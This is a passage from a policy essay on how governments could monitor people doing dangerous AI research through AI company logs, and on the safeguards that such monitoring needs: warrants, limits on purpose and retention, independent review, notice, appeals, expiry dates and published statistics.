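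AI companies already scan conversations for prohibited uses, and Scher sees little difficulty in adding AI research to the list. A company that finds a violation can close the account. The important change would be that a government would also learn of the violation and could open a criminal investigation. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court held that police need a warrant to read emails stored with an internet provider, and a court could reasonably treat chatbot conversations the same way.

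A monitoring body could routinely inspect the logs of a company's own research agents but leave the monitoring of customers' conversations to the company. If the company's software flagged a customer for serious danger, it could send officials a description without the customer's name. Officials would need a judge's approval to learn who the customer was.

### Safeguards and how they fail

To get a **warrant**, an official must explain to a judge why a search is necessary, but the judge usually hears only the official's side. The American court that approves national security surveillance rejected 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although the government changed or withdrew others after questions from the court. In 2019 an inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.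 A security-cleared lawyer who argued against each application could catch some errors like these. In AI cases, the judge would also need a technical adviser who didn't work for the monitoring body.

**Limits on purpose and retention** should stop officials from using a safety file for immigration or tax enforcement, and make them delete it when they close the case. The monitoring body may not control whether a file is deleted, so it is safest not to create one. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Removing names is a weak substitute for deletion. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite many studies that identified people in supposedly anonymous data.

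**Independent review** depends on the reviewers keeping their jobs. The board that criticised the phone records programme lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed three of its members. Reviewers would be harder to silence if they had fixed terms and only a court could dismiss them.

People can't contest a search they don't know about, so officials should give **notice**. Notice sometimes has to come later, because telling a hostile group in advance would let it destroy evidence, as Aum Shinrikyo did with its truck. Since delay can easily become permanent, a reasonable rule would require officials to notify a researcher within 90 days of opening a file, unless a judge extended the period, with fresh reasons for each extension.

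Researchers can't **appeal** against monitoring they don't know about. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the journalists, lawyers and campaigners who brought it couldn't prove that the government had monitored them. An AI law could let researchers ask an independent tribunal to check whether there is a file on them, even if they have no proof of one. Appeals also need to be quick. Chen spent a year away from his laboratory before the charges against him were dismissed.

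**Expiry dates** force legislators to reconsider a power, but legislators often renew it without much thought. The Patriot Act shows that an expiry date alone achieves little. Making renewal depend on evidence would help, such as an independent count of the dangerous projects that each monitoring method found and less intrusive methods missed.

**Published statistics** can mislead if officials count the wrong thing. The US government reported 212 applications for business records under national security law in 2012, but a single order could cover millions of customers' phone calls. A monitoring body should count the people whose data it collected as well as its orders. It should also publish how many of those people it cleared, how long that took, and whether people of any nationality or ethnic group were more likely to face an investigation and less likely to have done anything wrong.
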